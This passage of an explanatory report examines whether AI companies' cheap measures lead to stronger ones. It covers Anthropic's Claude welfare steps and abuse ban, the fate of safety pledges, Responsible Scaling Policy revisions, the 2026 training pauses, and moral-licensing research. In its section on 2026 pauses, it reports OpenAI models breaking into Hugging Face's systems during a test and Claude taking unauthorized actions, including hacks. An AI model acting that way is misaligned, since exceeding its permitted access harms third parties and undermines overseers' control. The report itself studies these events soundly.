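News reports have muddled how Anthropic enforces its rule against abusing Claude. An AFP article in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), attributes to the policy a sentence saying that Claude's ability to end abusive conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". SmarterArticles traces that sentence to the announcement that accompanied the new version of the policy; it isn't in the policy itself. The policy doesn't mention ending chats, but in it Anthropic reserves the right to warn users who break any of its rules, or to limit, suspend or end their access. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down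 on people who bully Claude*, notes that the wording on abuse doesn't mention bans, but this general clause would allow them.

Anthropic has said that ending the chat is the main means of enforcement, but the policy doesn't specify this, so Anthropic could change its practice without changing the policy. It could change the exemptions in the same way. Its announcement excludes ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research, but the policy itself contains only the words "sustained and needless".

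The ban applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including businesses that connect their own software to it directly or through a cloud provider. The main means of enforcement is Claude's ability to end conversations, which the announcement mentions only for Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's own chat and programming products, so it may not cover everyone the ban does. If someone wrote a program that sent Claude cruel messages all day through another route, Anthropic would have to notice and restrict the account. Covering these other routes is the ban's main addition to what Claude could already do.

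Anthropic may lose a few customers and face some ridicule over the rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has ever enforced the rule beyond ending chats unless it publishes how many warnings and suspensions it has issued.

The ban also does not protect other developers' models. Shortly before Anthropic announced it, a project called the AI Torture Chamber caused an outcry online. According to SmarterArticles, the project took the pattern from *The Pain Axis* and amplified it inside models from Alibaba and Mistral until they wrote things like "I feel like I'm drowning". People can run these models on their own computers, where Anthropic's policy does not apply. The ban's exemption for research might allow such an experiment even on Claude.

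Even if models feel nothing, the ban might do some good by discouraging people from practising cruelty. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told AFP that AI systems "reflect what we put in, at scale", and considered that reason enough for the ban. Evidence that the ban discourages cruelty would have to come from studying how users treat other people afterwards.

### The case for starting with cheap measures

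The idea of starting with cheap measures predates Anthropic's programme. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a detailed case for it in *Improving the Welfare of AIs: A Nearcasted Proposal* (2023). *Nearcasting* means planning on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon and resemble today's systems. Greenblatt looked for steps a developer could take under those conditions, such as trying to communicate with models about their preferences and giving them happy personas. A company competing to build AI is unlikely to make large sacrifices for systems that may feel nothing, but it may make small ones. Greenblatt calls such a plan far from sufficient.

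Long and colleagues also recommend three modest steps in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. Companies should acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and make sure their models' answers reflect this. They should assess their models for signs of consciousness and robust agency, adapting methods scientists use to assess animals. And they should prepare policies for treating models with an appropriate level of concern, starting by putting one person in charge of the issue.

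Anthropic has followed most of the first recommendation and some of the second. The third includes appointing someone to a job like Fish's, which Anthropic had done before the paper appeared, but it has done least on the rest of that recommendation. Its measures do not include criteria for what evidence about a model's welfare would lead it to change how it trains or sells that model.

Companies have good reasons to take cheap precautions early. Some become impossible later, since nobody can interview a model after deleting it. Tests on today's models also give researchers a baseline for later ones. And a company may find it easier to make a habit of considering its models' welfare now than after its business depends on ignoring it. Long and colleagues see this danger in the history of animal farming.

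Low cost is a sensible reason for choosing the first measure while nobody knows whether models can suffer. But a company that starts this way can come to require that every later measure be cheap too, and it will then never adopt an expensive one, however strong the evidence becomes. It could guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify spending more.

### What stronger measures would involve

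A stronger measure would address the things a developer does to its models most often, most obviously training. For example, Anthropic could track something like the pain pattern while a model trains on its tasks, then change or drop the tasks that trigger it most strongly. This might make the model worse at something customers pay for, which none of Anthropic's existing measures does.

A limit on training could also backfire, because the easiest way to reduce signs of distress is to train a model not to show them. If the model did suffer, it would go on suffering, and people would have lost a way of finding out. A useful limit would therefore rule out training a model directly to suppress the signs researchers use to detect distress.

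An independent assessment would let outsiders interview a model, study its activations and training records, and publish their findings without the company's approval. Eleos's interviews are a first step. With fuller access, an assessor could check whether an aversion the model describes corresponds to anything in its activations, and whether the company rewarded the model for describing it. Allowing this would mean Anthropic gives up control over its confidential methods and over what the public learns.

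Slower deployment would probably be the most expensive of these. A company might delay releasing a model until assessors finish, or limit how many copies it runs while a serious concern is unresolved. A few weeks' delay could cost a leading developer far more than all of Anthropic's current welfare measures combined.

Nobody yet knows whether limits on training or slower deployment would help the models at all. Critics who want Anthropic to do more can therefore make a stronger case for independent assessment than for either of these measures, because it would help show whether they are worth their cost.

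### Escalation or repetition

| Date | Measure | What Anthropic gave up | Whose conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Research programme | Salaries and computing time | Its researchers |
| August 2025 | Ending abusive conversations | A few conversations | Claude and abusive users |
| November 2025 | Keeping weights, interviewing models | Storage and staff time | Staff who retire models |
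| January 2026 | Welfare passages in the constitution | Very little | Mainly Claude |
| Early 2026 | Keeping Opus 3 available | Computing capacity | Staff who run the models |
| October 2026 | Ban on cruelty | Very little | Users |

Anthropic has kept adding measures, but their cost has not risen steadily. Keeping Opus 3 available was probably the most expensive product measure, and the ban that followed is one of the cheapest. No measure in the table delays a release or restricts how the company trains new models.

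Some of the steps are connected. Anthropic cited its tests of Opus 4 when it let Claude end conversations, and it presented the ban as consistent with that ability. The promise to retired models led to the interviews with Opus 3, which led to the blog. These connections support the stepping-stone view up to a point, since earlier measures supplied evidence and precedents for later ones. But most of them connect one cheap measure to another, whereas on the stepping-stone view cheap measures eventually lead to strong ones. The period is also short, at 18 months from the research programme to the announcement of the ban.

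There is little sign that other companies have followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), praised the promises to retired models for going further than anything he had seen at other AI labs, but said much more remained to be done. Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction, at least in public. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in September 2026 that AIs do not suffer and that granting them moral protections was "a recipe for disaster". His objection rests partly on safety.

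It isn't possible to tell from Anthropic's record whether its early measures caused the later ones. The same people may have been behind all of them. Fish co-authored *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and Anthropic supported an early project that the paper was based on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that the company was open to the idea that models could be conscious. With the same staff and chief executive, Anthropic might have banned cruelty in 2026 even if it had never let Claude end a conversation. Its models were also becoming more capable throughout this period, which would have made their welfare seem more pressing even without the early measures.

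The public record is also consistent with crowding out. If someone at Anthropic had proposed limits on training and a manager had replied that the company was already doing enough for its models, public announcements would not show it. Internal records might show which proposals the company rejected and why. If several similar developers adopted the same cheap measure at different times, researchers could also check whether the earlier adopters went on to do more than the others. At present, only one company has a long list of measures, and researchers have hardly any others to compare it with.

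### The charge that welfare measures are marketing

Many people doubt that any of this is serious. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Fish for 80,000 Hours, she began by asking whether AI welfare research was "bullshit". Some suspect that the measures are marketing, because a company that worries in public about its model's feelings suggests that the model is almost a person, which makes the product sound impressive. The publicity also takes little effort to get. The ban is one line in a long policy, but it drew coverage from AFP and CBS News, and TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reported "a huge debate" about treating AI as human.

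Anthropic's own wording counts against the charge of safetywashing, because the company has repeatedly described its welfare measures as small and its uncertainty as deep. It also did not promote the ban heavily. The introduction to its announcement mentions abuse of its models last, after weapons, surveillance, health and finance. According to Sood, the rule drew attention because of a screenshot that Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher, posted on X.

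The subject is also commercially awkward for Anthropic. If the public believed that Claude could suffer, people would ask whether Anthropic should be allowed to run so many copies of it and sell their labour. A company that cared only about sales might prefer to say, as Suleyman does, that its models feel nothing.

These replies make the charge less plausible, but they don't show that Anthropic is sincere. Any developer could ban cruelty or store old weights at little cost, so neither measure distinguishes a concerned company from an indifferent one. Keeping Opus 3 running is slightly better evidence, because it uses capacity that the company could have sold, though it also pleases customers who are fond of the model.

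Anthropic's next measures may be better evidence of its motives. A company that wanted publicity would favour measures that users notice and that fit in a headline. One that wanted to reduce suffering would also give up money where few people would see it, for instance by dropping a profitable training method because of its own test results.

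## What became of AI companies' safety pledges

AI companies were making pledges about safety well before they made any about their models' welfare. Enough time has passed to see what the companies did about several of those safety pledges.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over the next four years. Researchers inside an AI company compete for computing power, so this was a more serious offer than a statement of principles. But in May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI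 had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised 20 percent.

OpenAI's promise would have been hard to enforce in any case. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If a company's computing power triples every year (an invented rate), that fifth is about 2 percent of its 2025 total and less than 1 percent of its 2026 total. The announcement also set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have put off providing most of it until the fourth year. The public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked about it.

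### The White House commitments of 2023

In the same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

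Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

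The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but with eleven zeros and no company meeting more than two of the three indicators, it can't exceed 20.8.) Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

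The scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may do more than it discloses. Publishing details of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything. Some scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either.

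The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which a company has to do anyway to sell a product. The seven that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed next averaged 44.6 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House commitments did not require such reports.

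### How a safety framework works

The companies that signed pledges at the White House agreed to a fixed list of actions. In a safety framework, a company instead ties each protection to a particular danger, so its obligations grow as its models become more capable. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

A company first chooses a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic (2023) set one threshold for models that substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, and another for models that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

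A company then needs a test for each threshold. For self-replication, a model would reach the threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks. Nobody can test a model continuously, so the test has to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic planned to test again whenever a model's *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It wanted its tests to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that triggered no warning would therefore still be below the threshold at the next test.

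Each threshold also requires certain protections. Some apply as soon as the company has the model. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for example, required security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Others apply to release. For instance, experts must first try and fail to get dangerous help from the model.

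In the last step of a framework, the company decides whether to go ahead. It proceeds if the protections are ready. If they aren't, it has to stop training the model or withhold it until they are, which is the expensive part of the framework.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its protections fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

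The company also said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, because otherwise each developer could excuse its own model's risks by pointing to the others. It wrote in a footnote that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic revised the policy several times before it changed this promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) record changes in both directions:

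| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; signs of self-replication lead to more testing instead of automatic protections | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
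| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | A firm promise to pause only in two situations | Regular risk reports, with outside review of some |
| April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

Some of the loosening followed lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and said its techniques could not yet predict such a margin with confidence. The three-day delay hardly matters, but without the margin the company can't be sure that a model that passes one test will still be safe just before the next.

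Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 protections. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a public model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. That may be correct, but the company relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

The promise to pause remained after these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

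### The February 2026 revision

The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, until its own protections match theirs.

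Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor lacks strong protections. Yet the company gives this situation as its reason for the change, and commercial pressure to cut corners would be greatest then.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that announced the revision. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later protections might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The post quotes the research organisation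 RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

One argument against pausing is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models would add 5 (both figures are invented). A pause would remove Anthropic's 1 point, but the rivals' figure might rise because they would have less safety research to copy. A rise to 5.5 would still leave the total below the original 6, while a rise to 7 would push it above. The argument therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic makes its rivals, which nobody has measured and which Anthropic has an interest in overestimating.

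The revision also allows Anthropic to use an excuse it had rejected in 2023, that a model adds little risk given the risks other developers' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

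In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to pay for a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding. It has met at least one of these goals early. In February 2026 it set a deadline of January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. A company can evidently keep a nonbinding goal, though this one did not require Anthropic to hold back a product, and Anthropic judged its own success.

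### Outside grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives these results:

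| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

After the winter grades, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. This was one of the most important changes of the year, but the company's overall grade stayed the same. The reviewers criticised the change and advised Anthropic to reverse it, so the grade probably didn't move because it averages many other factors.

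The reviewers asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

The institute advocates for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for it in early 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. These leanings matter more for the grades, which are judgments, than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against company documents such as Anthropic's changelog.

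Missing answers may also have affected the ranking. The four companies that didn't complete the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the last four places. Companies that don't complete such surveys may be less careful, or the reviewers may have marked these four down for lack of evidence. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. Anthropic argues in its revised policy that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe.

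### Pauses in the second half of 2026

Soon after the index came out, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework deserves only part of the credit for the pause, because the break-in might have led even a company without a framework to pause.

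OpenAI's safety pledge clearly led to some of the safeguards that followed. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it then began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, including outside training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security requirements. The company has since released Astra, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model before its release.

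Anthropic paused some training after three incidents that it disclosed in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some of this training had not resumed by the start of September. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

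Anthropic paused twice in the same year it gave up its general promise to pause. Its new policy allowed this, and a line added in April made clear that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. These pauses suggest that an alarming incident, or pressure from staff, can lead a company to pause even if it hasn't promised to. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. Some in the industry saw the late-summer pauses as a direct result of the letter, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

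Outsiders can rely less on such pauses than on a promise, because the company decides when each one starts and ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* was more sceptical and suggested that companies could look like champions of safety without taking much initiative.

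It is unclear how much the six-week delay in November hurt Anthropic. It gave rivals time to catch up, but the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought caution was good for business, in which case a careless company might announce a delay too. The rise could also have had another cause, since rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend. A longer delay despite a falling share price would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

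Amodei also wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Testing a rule on a small scale before a law requires it is reasonable, but the trial won't show how the company would behave under a wait four to six times as long.

Other voluntary practices can lapse without a company revising its pledges. ITPro reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

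### Displaced, failed or eroded

A safety pledge that a company later weakened may have displaced a stronger safeguard, failed without displacing anything, or done some good first. The companies' records support some of these possibilities more than others.

OpenAI's computing pledge looks like a failure rather than a case of displacement, since there is no sign that the company would have given the team more computing power if it had promised nothing. The pledge could still have displaced something if it attracted researchers who would have done more useful work elsewhere, or if the team would otherwise have negotiated a smaller but binding computing budget. Interviews with the people who joined might show whether the first happened.

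Anthropic's policy did some good before the company weakened it. To meet its own ASL-3 requirements, Anthropic built *classifiers*, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It credits the policy for this and has promised to keep protections at least as strong. The classifiers count as a safeguard if they stop people who would otherwise have got serious help. Anthropic also wrote that it had met the requirements "at reasonable costs", and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where costs might have become unreasonable. This record therefore doesn't show that the policy could make the company accept a very expensive protection.

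Anthropic also claims that its example spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments later drew on such frameworks for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this happens. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would be a stepping stone between companies, but Amodei has a stake in the account. The British government was also urging developers to adopt such frameworks in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

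The case for displacement is weaker, though nobody can rule it out. Anthropic's promise to pause may have persuaded some people that they didn't need a law to stop a dangerous model. If so, they had neither once the company withdrew the promise. Showing this would take evidence that people stopped pressing for a law because of the promise. The 1,100 employees who signed the July letter evidently didn't think their companies' frameworks were enough.

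Displacement could also have happened within the revision itself. Anthropic gave up a strong promise and introduced reports and nonbinding goals in the same document, and the new measures may have made the loss easier for its board and staff to accept. But Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure only by defining the later protections so loosely that they would have been easy to meet. If so, the new measures replaced a promise that would soon have meant little. The board's records might show whether its members would have approved the change without the new measures.

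## Whether a good act makes people do less afterwards

Adopting new safety measures may have made it easier for Anthropic's leaders to give up an old promise. Psychologists call this kind of effect moral licensing and have looked for it in individuals since 2001. Early experiments seemed to show it clearly, but most of the larger ones that followed did not. The best remaining evidence concerns people who act in front of an audience, as AI companies often do.

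### The first experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made the idea well known with three experiments in 2001, which Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe in their review of the field, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. Some participants first had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. All participants then judged whether an imaginary job would suit a white person better than a Black person, or a man better than a woman. The scenario made the workplace sound hostile to Black people or to women, so participants could favour the white person or the man and claim to be protecting the other. Those who'd had the chance to reject prejudiced statements were more likely than the others to favour the white person or the man.

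In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin had people write short stories about themselves that included nine assigned words. Some people got flattering words, such as "caring" and "generous", and others got neutral ones, such as "book" and "keys". Those who wrote the flattering stories then pledged less money to charity. In another experiment, participants imagined managing a factory in an industry whose members had all agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time. Those who had written flattering stories ran their filters less. This scenario is unusually close to AI pledges because the manager is deciding how far to honour a voluntary commitment.

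Psychologists have proposed two ways a good act could lead to a worse one. With *moral credits*, the good act adds to a person's sense of being decent, so they can then do something worse and still feel decent overall. With *moral credentials*, the good act changes how the person sees the later one. For example, someone who has just rejected racist statements can prefer a white applicant and see the choice as a practical judgment, because they take the earlier rejection as evidence that they aren't racist.

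At an AI company, credits could link unrelated decisions. For example, an executive who had approved a welfare measure for the company's models might feel freer to cut the budget for biological-weapons tests. Credentials would work only between related decisions, and only when the later one is open to interpretation. If a company known for careful testing shortened a test, its staff might see this as a sensible saving because they think of their employer as careful. Credentials would be harder for people inside the company to notice, since nobody involved would think that standards had dropped.

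### What an effect size means

Experiments on licensing measure different things, such as dollars pledged or lies told, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically differ from one another:

d = (control group's average − licensed group's average) / standard deviation

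Suppose that people in the control group pledge $5 on average, people who first did a good deed pledge $4, and the standard deviation is $4. Then *d* is 0.25. Some researchers report Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same but corrects for small samples. In this section, a positive number means licensing and a negative one means the consistency effect, in which the good deed leads to better behaviour.

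*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.31. Licensing is the tendency to behave worse after a good act. At this effect size, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if licensing did not exist. The effect is modest, but it would matter if it applied to everyone who signs a safety pledge.

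The studies were also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. An experiment needs more than 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.31, and these studies averaged about 80 people in total. Most of them should have missed the effect even if it was real. Blanken and colleagues also found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back some of the weaker results.

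### Correcting for missing studies

Unpublished studies can make licensing appear to exist when it does not. Suppose that there is no such effect and that 100 teams each test for it on 40 people, with 20 in each group. Two or three teams will find by luck that the licensed group behaved significantly worse. With groups this small, a result has to reach a *d* of about 0.64 to count as significant, so each of these results will look large. If journals publish them and few of the others, the average of the published studies will show an effect.

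Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct this distortion in two ways. They started with a later and larger collection of studies than Blanken's and first fixed some mistakes in it, including an experiment with a *d* of about 0.5 that had been recorded as more than 3. After the fixes, the average *d* was 0.27.

One of their methods, called PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies need large effects to get published. It fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, a measure of imprecision, then extends the line to a standard error of zero, which is what an infinitely large study would have. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.4 find an average effect of 0.7, and studies with a standard error of 0.2 find 0.35, the line gives an effect of zero at a standard error of zero, so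 the method would put the true effect at zero. Applied to the real studies, it gave a *d* of −0.05.

Their other method, a selection model, estimates how likely a non-significant result is to be missing from the collection and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought that −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high, so the true average could be zero and is probably not much more than half of Blanken and colleagues' estimate.

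### Repeating the experiments

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Repeating an experiment with more people doesn't require those assumptions if the researchers publish whatever they find.

Blanken and three colleagues tried to replicate Sachdeva's experiments in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014). The original experiments had only 14 to 17 people in each group and found effects of about 0.6, with margins of error from slightly below zero to about 1.3. Blanken's team repeated the charity experiment with 105 Dutch students, the factory experiment with 150, and both together with 940 Americans online. They found no licensing in any of the three. When they pooled the original results with their own, the average effect was 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

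Around half of the participants in the replications ignored the instructions, for instance by writing about someone else, so the flattering words may have had little effect on them. But even the participants who wrote about themselves as asked showed no licensing.

Monin and Miller's result replicated better. A project that repeated their experiment at many sites, with more than 3,000 participants, did find licensing. Ferguson and colleagues report that the effect was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

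Both of these projects chose famous experiments, which may not be typical. For *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, narrowed 224 articles to about 110 experiments that they could run online, and instead picked from these at random. Doctoral students fixed their methods and analyses in advance, then repeated the chosen experiments with at least two and a half times as many participants as the originals.

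| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent amounts to two of the replications' 25 findings, and one of those two was only marginally significant. Five findings showed consistency. If the effect sizes in the replications are close to the truth, the typical original study had only an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it tested for. Donnelly and colleagues say that many of the original findings may be false, or that the effects may be real but much smaller than reported.

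Together, the replications make it unlikely that a good deed generally makes people behave noticeably worse afterwards. Later work has largely undermined the 2015 average of 0.31, which a critic might cite as proof that pledges weaken a company's resolve.

### When one good act leads to another

Researchers had been studying the opposite effect since the 1960s. In the *foot-in-the-door* technique, someone makes a small request that most people will accept, then a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, Robert Foss and Carolyn Dempsey asked some people to help promote a blood drive. Those who agreed were later more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to help.

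The usual explanation is *self-perception theory*, the psychologist Daryl Bem's 1972 proposal that people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. Someone who has helped a blood drive concludes that they are the kind of person who helps, so turning down the next request would feel out of character. Defenders of cheap safety measures expect companies to respond in a similar way.

Earlier reviews of licensing had left out most of these experiments because their designers had not set out to study licensing. Ferguson and colleagues included them, as long as the requests were for help with a good cause. They combined 217 results from 31,242 people, and the overall average was close to zero. The average depended on what people could do in the second step:

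| What people could do second | Results | Average effect | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something wrong, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 (licensing) | About zero |
| Something good, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 109 | 0.03 (neither) | Not calculated |
| Agree to another request for help | 37 | −0.44 (consistency) | −0.47 by one method; the other found no sign of missing studies |

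The Berkeley replications fit this pattern. Both of their licensing results involved wrongdoing, such as under-reporting taxable income, while all five consistency results involved the environment or charity.

People usually worry that a company that makes a gesture will then fail to add a stronger measure, which means doing less good. In the experiments closest to that case, leaving aside the foot-in-the-door studies, an earlier good deed made no difference on average. Dropping a protection or breaking a promise is more like doing something wrong, and the experiments on wrongdoing did show licensing before the correction. A gesture may therefore be more likely to weaken existing safeguards than to prevent new ones, but even that is doubtful because the corrected figures are about zero.

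The foot-in-the-door results support the stepping-stone view more strongly, but only when someone follows up with a larger request, as always happened in those experiments. A government that persuades a company to share its test results can come back a year later and ask to run the tests itself. A company that writes its own pledge may never receive a second request, and the experiments give no reason to think it will take a harder step unprompted. The requests were also small by corporate standards, such as wearing a badge for a cause or giving someone directions. An engineer who agrees to fill in a safety form may well agree to a longer one, but we can infer little from this about whether a board will agree to delay a product.

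The foot-in-the-door figure might be inflated too. The studies averaged fewer than 100 people each, and many date from decades when nobody kept records of unpublished work. Ferguson and colleagues could not find any unpublished studies, and they caution that the true effect may be smaller.

### What might decide between licensing and consistency

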